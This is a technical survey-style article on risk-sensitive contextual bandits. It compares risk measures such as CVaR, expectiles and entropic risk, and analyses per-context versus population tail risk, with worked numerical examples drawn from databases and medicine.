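# Risk-Sensitive Contextual Bandits: Learning Policies That Control the Tail of Losses

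## What is a contextual bandit, and what does minimising the average loss miss?

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round, a learner (an algorithm that improves with experience) sees information about the current situation, picks one action from a set, and observes the loss of only that action. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler in front of a row of machines learns about a machine only by playing it. Websites use contextual bandits to choose recommendations, and mobile health apps have used them too. The usual goal is a low average loss. A risk-sensitive contextual bandit instead scores each action with a risk measure, a function that turns a distribution of losses into one number and gives weight to the worst outcomes.

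A database's query optimizer decides how to carry out each request for data, and it has many settings. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of settings as a contextual bandit. The context is the set of candidate plans for the incoming query, an action is a bundle of hints that switches off some of the optimizer's methods, and the loss can be the running time. Running the query under one bundle doesn't reveal how long it would have taken under another.

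### The protocol and the usual goal

A contextual bandit problem has $T$ rounds and $K$ actions. In round $t$ the learner receives a context $x_t$, picks an action $a_t$, and observes the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$, a number between 0 and 1. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) allows the contexts to come in any order, even one that an adversary chooses in response to the learner's past behaviour. Each loss, however, is drawn at random from a distribution that the adversary must fix before play begins. Much of the literature uses rewards, which the learner tries to maximise, instead of losses. A reward $r$ corresponds to a loss $1-r$, and the results carry over with the direction reversed.

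A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. If an action does badly on its first trial by bad luck, a learner that always picks the action with the lowest predicted loss may never try it again and correct the error. The learner therefore has to explore, which means choosing actions partly for the information they provide, at the risk of a higher loss now.

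Regret measures how well the learner manages this. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true mean loss of action $a$ in context $x$. Mean-based regret is then

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f^*(x_t,a_t)-\min_{a} f^*(x_t,a)\Big),$$

the total amount by which the chosen actions were worse, on average, than the best action for each context. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average shortfall per round goes to zero.

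Modern algorithms predict losses with a regression oracle, meaning any regression method that the bandit algorithm can call as a subroutine. The oracle predicts a loss for each action, the bandit algorithm uses the predictions to choose an action, and the observed loss goes back to the oracle as a new training example. Foster and Rakhlin measure the oracle's performance by $R$, the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in some class, such as linear models or neural networks. If the class contains the true function $f^*$, an assumption known as realizability, their algorithm has regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{KTR}$, with high probability. For a finite class of $N$ functions, $R$ can be as low as $2\log N$, so regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The approach is appealing largely because regression is routine, whereas an older family of general-purpose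 methods relied on a classification subroutine that is intractable even for simple classes. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (Rucker, Zhu and Mineiro, 2023) takes the same approach when the set of actions is infinite.

The mean of a random loss is the number with the smallest expected squared distance from it, so an oracle that minimises squared error learns only the mean of each loss distribution.

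### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a problem has one context and two actions. Action A always gives a loss of 0.15. Action B gives a loss of 0.05 with probability 0.95 and 1.0 with probability 0.05, so its mean loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.0975. The regression oracle's estimates converge to 0.15 for A and 0.0975 for B, although B never produces a loss of 0.0975. A learner that minimises the mean therefore converges on B, and from then on it incurs the maximum loss of 1.0 about once every twenty rounds.

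This is correct behaviour by the standard of mean regret. Over 1,000 rounds, A's total loss is 150 and B's is about 97.5, including the losses from about fifty disasters. Each round on A adds 0.0525 to the regret, so a better regret guarantee means more rounds on B and more disasters. Disasters could become twice as frequent without changing the choice, because B has the lower mean loss until its disaster probability passes about 10.5 percent.

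Whether B is a mistake depends on whether the losses offset one another. For a firm that pays every bill from one account, nineteen cheap rounds do make up for an expensive one. If the rounds are twenty different patients, the good results of nineteen do not help the twentieth. Changing the loss scale can also correct the choice. If a disaster is scored as 2.1 instead of 1.0, B's mean rises to 0.1525, which is higher than A's. Someone who can assign the right loss to every bad outcome in advance may therefore need no other objective. A risk measure suits someone who cannot do this but can say how much of the tail needs protection.

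Medicine is the standard example. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a clinician who accepts slightly lower average efficacy in return for fewer severe adverse events. In pricing, a seller may give up some average profit to avoid losing a sale by quoting too high. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang, 2022) notes that contextual bandits have spread fastest in recommendation, where the worst outcome is an annoyed user. It presents risk-aversion as a way to extend their use to logistics, finance and self-tuning software, where bad outcomes are tolerable but worth avoiding.

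The software case is the best documented. Marcus and colleagues show that a hint forbidding one method, the loop join, makes one benchmark query three times faster and another almost fifty times slower. They call it a "tail catastrophe" when a learned optimizer beats the conventional kind on average but runs some queries a hundred times slower. Their own system improved both the tail and the average, perhaps partly because it has a limited set of actions and only steers a conventional optimizer, never replacing it. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes a contextual bandit used in a system that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. Slowdowns were unacceptable for critical workloads, so the team let the bandit change only one optimizer rule per job and added a second model, trained on test runs, to reject suggestions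 likely to do harm. This protection against the tail sat outside the learner. Two members of the team, Mineiro and Zhang, also wrote the paper with Farsang, which builds the protection into the learner's objective. Three years after the Microsoft deployment, *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) still found industry hesitant to adopt learned optimizers, partly because of the risk of slowdowns.

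### Why a tail is harder to learn than a mean

A third action that always gives a loss of 0.0975 would have the same mean as B but no disasters, and a learner that tracks only means could not distinguish the two. Any score that does distinguish them must depend on more of the loss distribution than its mean, including the part that the data cover worst.

In the example, each trial of B has a one in twenty chance of disaster. After twenty trials, there is a 36 percent chance that no disaster has occurred. Every recorded loss for B is then 0.05, and B looks better than A by any criterion, however cautious. It takes 59 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one disaster, and a single disaster is poor evidence of how often they happen.

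Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, work out how much regret increases when a learner targets the worst outcomes instead of the mean. They score each action by its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes, and begin with bandits that have no contexts. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, the unavoidable regret for the mean is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. For CVaR, they prove that every learner has regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT/\tau}$ on some problem, once $T$ is large enough.

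The hard problem needs only losses of 0 and 1. One action has a loss of 1 with probability τ, and another has a loss of 1 with the slightly smaller probability τ − ε. The worst fraction τ of the first action's outcomes are all losses of 1, so its CVaR is 1. The second action's CVaR is 1 − ε/τ. The learner can detect this gap of ε/τ only by counting rare losses, which takes on the order of τ/ε² plays. That is about 1/τ times as many plays as it would need to detect an equally large gap between two ordinary means. With τ = 0.05, the factor is twenty, and the regret grows by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The lower bound means that no method can avoid this increase, and an algorithm in the same paper matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

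More recently, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) seem to contradict this in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, where they conclude that sensitivity to risk does not increase the growth rate of regret. Their score comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give rare events more weight than their probability warrants. The two results differ in what the learner knows at the start. In the main theorem of Dey and colleagues, the learner already knows the distribution of the noise around each action's mean. It has to learn only the mean, and an error in the mean changes the score by at most twice the size of that error. When they drop that assumption, the bound includes a further term for learning the noise distribution.

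Learning also does damage along the way. The 59 trials of B produce about three disasters on average. Standard bandit algorithms favour actions they have tried little, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, argue that this is the wrong approach where a trial can wear out a robot or force an energy supplier to buy emergency power. When two actions have equally good observed tails, their algorithm, MARAB, prefers the one it has tried more often. But it may never retry an action that had an unlucky start. Their regret analysis covers only a limiting case, in which each action is judged by its worst observed outcome, and it assumes that the action with the best worst case also has the best mean. A and B violate that assumption. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues is optimistic and has the stronger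 guarantee, but that guarantee covers total regret over a long run and does not ensure few accidents at the start.

### From mean-variance to contexts

Research on risk in bandits began without contexts. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013, first presented in 2012) is the usual starting point. It scores an action by its variance minus a multiple of its mean reward, a mean-variance criterion taken from Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory. The work was motivated by clinical trials, where a treatment that works best on average may also vary most between patients.

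They scored the variability of the learner's whole sequence of outcomes, which revealed that switching between actions can add variability of its own. They named this exploration risk. Suppose two actions have fixed losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and the aim is to minimise variance. Choosing the same action every time gives zero variance, so neither action is a wrong choice. But their algorithm cannot distinguish the two and alternates between them, so its sequence of losses has a variance of 0.04 however long it runs.

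Researchers soon studied other risk measures, such as entropic risk, which weights large losses exponentially, and CVaR, which Galichet and colleagues used. In 2018, Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi gave a general treatment of many criteria. By 2022, when Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan published *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, a simpler form of regret had become common. It applies the risk measure to each chosen action separately and adds up the shortfalls against the best action, which leaves out the variability that comes from switching between actions.

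That form also suits contexts better. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2022) point out that the variance of a whole sequence makes little sense as a target when each action's mean changes with the context. They proved a regret bound for a contextual bandit under the mean-variance criterion, with mean rewards linear in the context and a fixed variance for each action, so the context can change an action's average reward but not its risk.

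Farsang and colleagues published their algorithm some months later, in 2022, and revised the paper in 2023. Their claim that it is the first risk-averse contextual bandit with an online regret guarantee is too broad as worded, given the earlier bound by Lin and colleagues. But their result is much more general, since it works with any class of functions that an online regression method can learn, and the risk of an action may vary with the context. Earlier contextual proposals either kept the mean as the objective and used risk only to adjust how much they explored, or required a separate risk measurement with each loss.

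Tan and colleagues ended their survey by asking which risk measure one should use for a given trial or portfolio, a question they called philosophical. Farsang and colleagues chose the expectile, largely because their method needs a measure that regression can estimate.

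## Which number should stand for the tail?

The expectile is one of five risk measures that recur in work on bandits. The five lead to different choices in the earlier example between A, a certain loss of 0.15, and B, which usually gives a loss of 0.05 but has a 5 percent chance of a loss of 1.0. A scores 0.15 on all five because its loss never varies, so the choice depends on whether B scores above or below 0.15.

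### Five ways to score B

Write $L$ for the random loss of an action and $\tau$ for the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes that counts as the tail. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss level at which that worst share begins:

$$\text{VaR}_\tau(L)=\min\{x : P(L\le x)\ge 1-\tau\}.$$

With τ = 0.10, value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that at least 90 percent of losses do not exceed. For B it is 0.05, since 95 percent of B's losses are 0.05. A learner that minimises VaR therefore picks B, as does one that minimises the mean. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this choice, and neither does its frequency until it passes 10 percent. A learner that minimises the mean switches to A at about 10.5 percent, so VaR adds almost no protection in this example. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, described VaR as still the industry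 standard in finance, despite the very large losses that can occur beyond its threshold.

CVaR averages over the whole of the worst share τ, so it does count the size of the disaster. B's worst 10 percent consists of its disasters, which fill half of it, and ordinary losses of 0.05, which fill the other half. Its CVaR is therefore

$$\frac{0.05\times 1.0+0.05\times 0.05}{0.10}=0.525,$$

and A wins easily. A common shorthand describes CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR. That works for continuous distributions but fails here, because the only loss of B's beyond 0.05 is 1.0. A second formula avoids the problem:

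$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L)=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac{1}{\tau}\,E\big[(L-c)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For B, setting c = 0 gives 0.975, c = 0.15 gives 0.575, and c = 0.05 gives the minimum, 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95/0.10 = 0.525. The best c is the VaR. That is why Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, could present a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. Two years later, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treated the distributions that come from scenarios and finite samples, which have jumps like B's.

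CVaR can also be interpreted as a worst-case mean when the assumed probabilities are wrong. Föllmer and Weber show that it equals the highest mean loss an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/τ. With τ = 0.10, the opponent can raise B's disaster probability from 5 percent to 50 percent, and the mean becomes 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. CVaR does not reflect differences among outcomes outside the tail. Dey and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that CVaR averages disasters with ordinary outcomes when disasters are rarer than τ. At τ = 0.05, disasters fill the whole tail, and B's CVaR is 1.0.

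Entropic risk has no cut-off, and every outcome enters the formula:

$$\text{Ent}_\beta(L)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta L}\big].$$

At β = 1 the expectation for B is 0.95 × 1.0513 + 0.05 × 2.7183 = 1.1346, and its logarithm is 0.126, so B is still preferred. At β = 5 the expectation is 0.95 × 1.2840 + 0.05 × 148.41 = 8.640, with logarithm 2.156, and dividing by 5 gives 0.431. The preference flips at a β of about 1.55. As β rises from zero, entropic risk increases from the mean towards the worst possible loss. Here too an opponent can change the probabilities, but the cap is replaced by a penalty that grows with the distance from the true distribution. At β = 5 the opponent's best choice is to raise B's disaster probability to 86 percent, despite the penalty.

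For small β, entropic risk is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, which is the mean-variance criterion again, written for losses as $E[L]+\lambda\,\text{Var}(L)$ with λ above zero. B's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95² ≈ 0.0429, so its score is 0.140 at λ = 1 and 0.183 at λ = 2. The preference flips at about λ = 1.22. The criterion's weakness is that it penalises unexpectedly low losses as heavily as unexpectedly high ones. Suppose one action usually gives a loss of 0.45 but gives 0.95 one time in ten, and another usually gives 0.55 but gives 0.05 one time in ten. Both have mean 0.5 and variance 0.0225, so they get the same score at every λ.

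The expectile treats the two directions differently. Newey and Powell introduced it in 1987 as the number $e$ that minimises an asymmetric squared error,

$$(1-q)\,E\big[(L-e)_+^2\big]+q\,E\big[(e-L)_+^2\big].$$

At q = 1/2 the two sides have equal weight and the minimiser is the mean. Below 1/2, losses above $e$ count for more, which pushes $e$ up. Setting the derivative to zero gives a balance condition, $(1-q)E[(L-e)_+]=q\,E[(e-L)_+]$. For B at q = 0.2 this reads

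$$0.8\times 0.05\,(1-e)=0.2\times 0.95\,(e-0.05),$$

so e = 0.0495/0.23 ≈ 0.215, and A wins.

At q = 0.2, a loss that exceeds the score counts four times as much as one that falls short of it by the same amount. The expectile depends on both ends of the distribution, so a better ordinary outcome can partly make up for a worse disaster. *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (Lakshmanan and Pichler, 2023) gives two upper bounds on the expectile. When losses cannot be negative, it is at most (1 − q)/q times the mean, or four times the mean at q = 0.2. It also never exceeds the CVaR at τ = q/(1 − q), which at q = 0.2 is the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, or 0.24 for B. An expectile at q = 0.2 is therefore a milder measure than a CVaR at τ = 0.10.

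The levels have different meanings, so it helps to compare the measures on a common scale. Keep B's two losses fixed and vary only how often the disaster happens. Each measure then has a highest disaster rate at which it still ranks B level with A or better:

| Measure and level | Score of B at a 5% disaster rate | Choice | Highest disaster rate it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0975 | B | 10.5% |
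| VaR, τ = 0.10 | 0.05 | B | 10% |
| CVaR, τ = 0.10 | 0.525 | A | 1.1% |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.126 | B | 6.6% |
| Entropic risk, β = 5 | 0.431 | A | 0.6% |
| Expectile, q = 0.2 | 0.215 | A | 2.9% |
| Mean-variance, λ = 2 | 0.183 | A | 3.7% |

### Two measures called EVaR

Farsang and colleagues define the measure above, with the same formula and the same q, but call it "Entropic Value at Risk", or EVaR. They use "expectile" for the minimiser and "expectile loss" for the squared error.

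The name normally belongs to a different measure, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced about a decade earlier. His EVaR starts from entropic risk, adds a charge for the tail fraction, and takes the best β:

$$\min_{\beta>0}\ \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log E\big[e^{\beta L}\big]+\log\frac{1}{\tau}\Big).$$

It is an upper bound on CVaR at the same τ. For B at τ = 0.10 it is about 0.89, compared with 0.525 for CVaR and 0.215 for the expectile at q = 0.2. A reader who looked up the standard definition and used it in the algorithm of Farsang and colleagues would have a much more cautious target, which their squared-error regression does not estimate. The theorem they cite to support their choice is about expectiles, and its source uses that word.

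### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that they thought a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For a risk measure ρ and losses X and Y, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
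- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The motivation was financial regulation, where the risk of a position is the capital a firm must hold against it. Subadditivity then means that a merger creates no extra risk. Without it, a bank could reduce its required capital by splitting itself in two.

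VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. Take two independent assets, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At τ = 0.05 each has a VaR of 0, because its probability of loss is below τ. Someone who holds both has a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent chance of losing at least 1, so the VaR of the pair is 1, although the separate VaRs add up to 0. CVaR is 0.8 for each asset and about 1.03 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1.6. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR does not have this defect when losses follow a normal distribution and τ is at most one half. The defect arises with skewed distributions, which are the usual reason for wanting a risk measure. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR, under the name expected shortfall, in its rules for market risk.

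CVaR is coherent, and so is the expectile when q is at most one half. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) reports that the inequality in the fourth axiom reverses on the risk-seeking side. Ziegel (2013) showed in *Coherence and elicitability* that, among measures that depend only on the loss distribution, expectiles are the only coherent ones that regression can estimate directly by minimising an expected error.

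Emmer and colleagues also point out that an expectile, even when coherent, can show a diversification benefit that does not exist. Suppose one loss of 1 occurs in the worst 5 percent of scenarios and another loss of 1 occurs in the worst 50 percent, including those same scenarios. Neither offsets the other. At q = 0.2 their expectiles are 0.174 and 0.8, which add up to 0.974, yet the expectile of the combined loss is only 0.88. CVaR at τ = 0.10 is 0.5 and 1.0 for the separate losses and 1.5 for the combined loss, which is exactly their sum.

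Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity. If every loss of B doubles, its entropic risk at β = 1 nearly triples, from 0.126 to 0.350. Doubling B is the same as adding B to itself, so entropic risk fails subadditivity as well. Föllmer and Weber do not regard this as a serious fault. Positive homogeneity implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any multiple of its size, which they find questionable, since a gamble that a firm can absorb might ruin it at a thousand times the scale. They prefer convexity, a weaker requirement that entropic risk meets, under which dividing an investment between two positions is never riskier than the riskier of the two.

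Mean-variance fails monotonicity, which is a worse problem. Suppose one action always gives a loss of 1, and another gives 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second is never worse and sometimes better, but at λ = 2 it scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.09 = 1.08 while the first scores 1, so a learner that minimises this score picks the first. For a bandit, this failure matters more than any other in the list, because no user wants an action that is never better and sometimes worse, whereas subadditivity matters most when several losses fall on the same account.

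Subadditivity concerns the sum of two losses in the same scenario, which is easy to confuse with a random choice between two actions. Farsang and colleagues describe the related convexity axiom as a statement about "stochastic mixtures", although their inequality is about weighted sums. The difference is large for CVaR. If one action always gives a loss of 0 and another always gives a loss of 1, their CVaRs average 0.5, but a learner that tosses a fair coin between them has a CVaR of 1 at τ = 0.5, because the worst half of its outcomes are all 1. The axioms alone are therefore not enough to determine what happens when a learner pools losses over many contexts.

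### How far an error in the distribution can move the score

A learner never knows the loss distribution exactly, so it matters how strongly each measure reacts to a mistake. Let ε be the largest gap between the true distribution function, which gives the probability of a loss at or below each level, and the estimated one. Wan and colleagues prove bounds for several measures. For losses between 0 and 1, an error of ε moves the mean by at most ε and moves CVaR by at most

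$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

For entropic risk with positive β, the bound is

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(e^{\beta}-1)}{\beta}.$$

For the mean-variance criterion it is (1 + 3λ)ε.

The CVaR bound cannot be improved. Suppose an action always gives a loss of 0, but the estimate wrongly assigns a small probability ε to a loss of 1. Losses of 1 then make up a proportion ε/τ of the estimated worst share τ, so the estimated CVaR is exactly ε/τ instead of 0. The same example comes close to the entropic bound when ε is small. The entropic bound's multiplier is 1.7 at β = 1 but 29 at β = 5, which is more than CVaR's multiplier of 20 at τ = 0.05.

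The balance condition yields a similar bound for the expectile. Changing the distribution function by ε disturbs the difference between the two sides of the condition by at most (1 − q)ε, when q is below one half. Moving $e$ by some amount changes that difference by at least q times the amount. The expectile can therefore move by at most

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,\varepsilon,$$

which is 4ε at q = 0.2.

No such bound exists for VaR. At τ = 0.05, B's VaR is 0.05 if disasters happen exactly 5 percent of the time and 1.0 if they happen 5.1 percent of the time, so an error of 0.001 in the distribution moves the score across almost its whole range. The jump may never appear in ordinary continuous distributions, but actions like B are the kind people want a risk measure for.

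Suppose the learner has observed 1,000 losses for one action in one context. A standard inequality for distribution functions guarantees, with 95 percent probability, that the error ε is at most about 0.043. The resulting bound is 0.17 for the expectile at q = 0.2 and 0.43 for CVaR at τ = 0.10. For entropic risk at β = 5, the bound is larger than 1 and therefore uninformative. These are worst cases. A sample estimates the distribution function more precisely near its upper end than in the middle, and a finer analysis can use this, which is how the CVaR regret of Wang, Kallus and Sun can grow with 1/√τ instead of 1/τ.

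The constants also qualify Wan and colleagues' conclusion that general risk criteria are statistically no harder than the mean. The error shrinks at the same rate for both as the sample grows, but the sensitivity constant multiplies it, so for CVaR at τ = 0.05 their guarantee is twenty times weaker than the one for the mean.

### Who sets the level?

Farsang and colleagues compare q = 0.2 with the risk-neutral q = 0.5 in many of their experiments, and they state that the choice of q lies outside the algorithm and depends on how risk-averse the decision maker is. The same is true of τ, β and λ. Data can show how often B goes wrong, but the decision maker has to judge how many good rounds it takes to justify one disaster.

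The tail fraction is the easiest level to discuss with someone outside the field, because "protect the slowest 5 percent of requests" has an obvious meaning. β and λ are harder to discuss because their meaning depends on the unit of loss. If the learner divides dollar losses by 1,000 to get values between 0 and 1, then β = 5 corresponds to 0.005 per dollar, and anyone who changes the scaling has to change β too. VaR, CVaR and expectile levels stay the same when the units change.

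One practical method is to ask the decision maker what disaster rate would make A and B equally good, given that B saves 0.10 on every ordinary round in the example. If the answer is 5 percent, β is about 1.55, q is about 0.31, λ is about 1.22 and the CVaR's τ is 0.475. With these settings, the four measures also give B nearly the same score when disasters are rarer. At a rate of 0.5 percent, each score is about 0.06.

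The measures give different values when disasters are common. At a disaster rate of 50 percent, entropic risk is 0.69, the expectile 0.71, mean-variance 0.80 and CVaR 1.0. CVaR reaches the maximum because disasters fill its whole tail, so its value is the same for a 50 percent chance of disaster as for certain disaster. A single question can therefore set a measure's level, but choosing between the measures takes a second question about a different kind of gamble.

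The sensitivity constants affect this choice because a smaller τ or q requires more data. For a team with few observations, raising τ until the estimates are stable is sometimes the only workable option. But this changes which outcomes the system protects against, so whoever is accountable for the disasters should agree to it.

Another approach bases the weights on how people actually choose. Cumulative prospect theory replaces the probability of exceeding each loss level with a distorted version. In the simplified form that Dey and colleagues use, B's score is 0.05 + 0.95 × w(0.05), where w is the distortion function. With w(p) = min(p/τ, 1), this expression gives the CVaR. With one common choice of w from behavioural economics, a 5 percent chance counts as about 16 percent, so B scores 0.198 and A is preferred. Dey and colleagues motivate the theory with a public-health decision between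 saving 200 lives for certain and a 35 percent chance of saving 600. The gamble has the higher mean, 210, but the same distortion function reduces its value to about 182, which matches most people's preference for the certain option.

The function also overweights rare good outcomes. Suppose an action gives a loss of 1.0 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 0.05 otherwise. Its mean loss is 0.9525, but the function gives the 5 percent chance of the low loss a weight of about 32 percent, which reduces the score to 0.695. A learner with this objective would choose that action over a certain loss of 0.75. The theory may describe people correctly, since they do buy lottery tickets, but a hospital or a database team that wants protection from disasters would probably not want a system that gambles this way.

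## Is the tail measured within each context or over everyone?

So far we have compared A and B in a single context, where each action has one loss distribution. With many contexts, a policy has a different loss distribution in each, and there are two ways to reduce them to one number. Per-context risk applies the risk measure within each context and then averages the results. Population risk pools the losses from all contexts and applies the risk measure once. The two always agree when the risk measure is the mean. With other risk measures, they usually give different numbers and sometimes favour different actions.

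Many papers call per-context risk "conditional" and population risk "marginal". In conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), "conditional" instead refers to outcomes being in the tail, so CVaR can be measured either within each context or over the population.

### Two kinds of regret

Write $\rho_t(a)$ for the risk of action $a$'s loss in the context of round $t$. Farsang and colleagues use per-context regret, which replaces the mean loss in ordinary regret with this risk:

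$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\rho_t(a_t)-\min_a \rho_t(a)\Big).$$

Every round has its own benchmark, so the contexts can still come in any order.

Population regret compares whole policies. If $L_\pi$ is the loss of policy $\pi$ in a randomly drawn context, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, it is

$$\rho(L_\pi)-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\rho(L_{\pi'}).$$

Measuring the tail over everyone requires a fixed distribution of contexts, because otherwise there is no single pooled distribution to score. The pooled score also can't be written as a sum over rounds, since the effect of one choice on it depends on the losses in other contexts. For the mean, a guarantee that holds for any sequence of contexts also gives a guarantee for randomly drawn ones. Farsang and colleagues point out that for tail risk, the same step gives only a guarantee about average per-context risk.

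### How losses elsewhere can change a choice

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts. In the first, the loss is 1 whatever the learner does. In the second, a steady action always gives a loss of 0.35, and a variable action gives a loss of 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The score is CVaR at τ = 0.75, an unusually wide tail chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Within the second context, the variable action's worst 75 percent consists of all its losses of 0.5 and half its losses of 0. Its CVaR is 0.25/0.75 = 0.333, which beats 0.35, so per-context CVaR favours the variable action. In the pooled distribution, losses of 1 take up 50 of the 75 percentage points in the tail. That leaves room for only the worse half of the outcomes in the second context. Population CVaR is

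$$\frac{0.5\times 1+0.25\times 0.35}{0.75}=0.783$$

with the steady action and

$$\frac{0.5\times 1+0.25\times 0.5}{0.75}=0.833$$

with the variable one, so it favours the steady action.

If the loss in the first context is 0 instead of 1, population CVaR switches to the variable action in the second context, even though nothing in that context has changed. The variable action's CVaR is 0.167, against 0.233 for the other action. The tail is now large enough to include every outcome in the second context, so population CVaR favors the action with the lower mean loss there.

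A narrower tail can instead leave the learner with no reason to prefer either action in the only context where its choice matters. If the first context again has a loss of 1 and τ is 0.5 or less, unavoidable losses fill the whole tail, so population CVaR is 1 for both actions. A database where some queries are slow under every plan could have this problem.

The ranking under the expectile can also reverse, here in the opposite direction. At q = 0.2, the variable action has an expectile of 0.4 within the second context, so per-context risk is lower with the steady action, at 0.35. With losses of 1 in the first context, the population expectile is 0.87 with the steady action and 0.85 with the variable one. Every loss in the second context is below both population expectiles, so only the mean loss in that context affects the comparison, and the variable action has the lower mean.

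Liu Leqi and Edward Kennedy (2021), in *Median Optimal Treatment Regimes*, object to this kind of influence in rules that assign medical treatments according to patients' characteristics. If a rule optimises a quantile of the pooled outcomes, unrelated patients in other groups can affect which treatment a group receives. They propose giving each group the treatment with the better median outcome for that group, and judging a rule by the average of the group medians.

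### From low risk in every context to low risk overall

Suppose a policy keeps the risk in every context at or below some level $b$. For VaR, entropic risk and the expectile, the population risk is then at most $b$ as well. For each of these measures, having a risk of at most $b$ is equivalent to a condition on a probability or an expected value:

- VaR: $P(L\le b)\ge 1-\tau$.
- Entropic risk: $E[e^{\beta L}]\le e^{\beta b}$.
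- Expectile: $(1-q)E[(L-b)_+]\le q\,E[(b-L)_+]$.

The third line is the expectile's balance condition with an inequality in place of the equals sign. Raising $b$ shrinks the left side and increases the right, so the inequality holds exactly when $b$ is at or above the expectile. A probability or expected value over the whole population is the average of its values within the contexts. A condition that holds in every context therefore holds for the pooled losses, which proves the bound. (The argument is close to a property called convex level sets, which also helps determine whether regression can estimate a measure.)

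CVaR has no such condition, because the best threshold $c$ in its formula can differ between contexts. Take τ = 0.5. A sure loss of 0.5 has a CVaR of 0.5. So does a loss that is 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If each distribution describes one of two equally likely contexts, the worst half of the pooled outcomes contains 12.5 percentage points of losses of 1 and 37.5 points of losses of 0.5. The population CVaR is

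$$\frac{0.125\times 1+0.375\times 0.5}{0.5}=0.625,$$

although no context has a CVaR above 0.5.

The damage is limited when losses cannot be negative, because a CVaR of at most $b$ in every context then keeps the population CVaR at or below $2b$. The opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/τ. If the opponent gives a context $m$ times its usual weight, that context contributes at most $b$ when $m$ is below 1 and at most $mb$ otherwise. Both are at most $(1+m)b$, and $m$ averages 1 across contexts, so the total is at most $2b$.

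A policy can come close to this limit. Let τ = 0.05, and suppose 95 percent of contexts have a loss of 1 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise, while the other 5 percent always have a loss of 0.1. Every context has a CVaR of 0.1, but the population CVaR is 0.186. Someone who needs a population CVaR below 0.2 can therefore aim for 0.1 in every context, which is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

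### Does the average bound the population risk?

Farsang and colleagues minimise the average of the per-context risks, which gives weaker control than limiting each one. They justify this choice partly with the false claim that, for coherent measures, this average is an upper bound on population risk. The earlier coin toss between sure losses of 0 and 1 is a counterexample if the two losses occur in separate, equally likely contexts. The average per-context risk is then 0.5 under any coherent measure, but the population CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 1 and the population expectile at q = 0.2 is 0.8.

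Pooling contexts mixes two distributions, so the good context does nothing to reduce the loss of a person who draws the bad one. The mistake is again to treat a mixture as a sum. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, illustrate the difference with variance, which tends to fall when someone combines two random losses and to rise when someone picks one of them at random.

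The claimed bound also fails for every other risk-averse measure. If each value of a loss distribution with finitely many values is a separate context with a sure loss, the average per-context risk is the mean. The bound would then require the risk of every such distribution to be no higher than its mean. Acciaio and Svindland (2013) prove a more general result in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* Under a mild continuity condition, the mean is the only normalised convex risk measure, among those that depend only on the loss distribution, for which the bound always holds.

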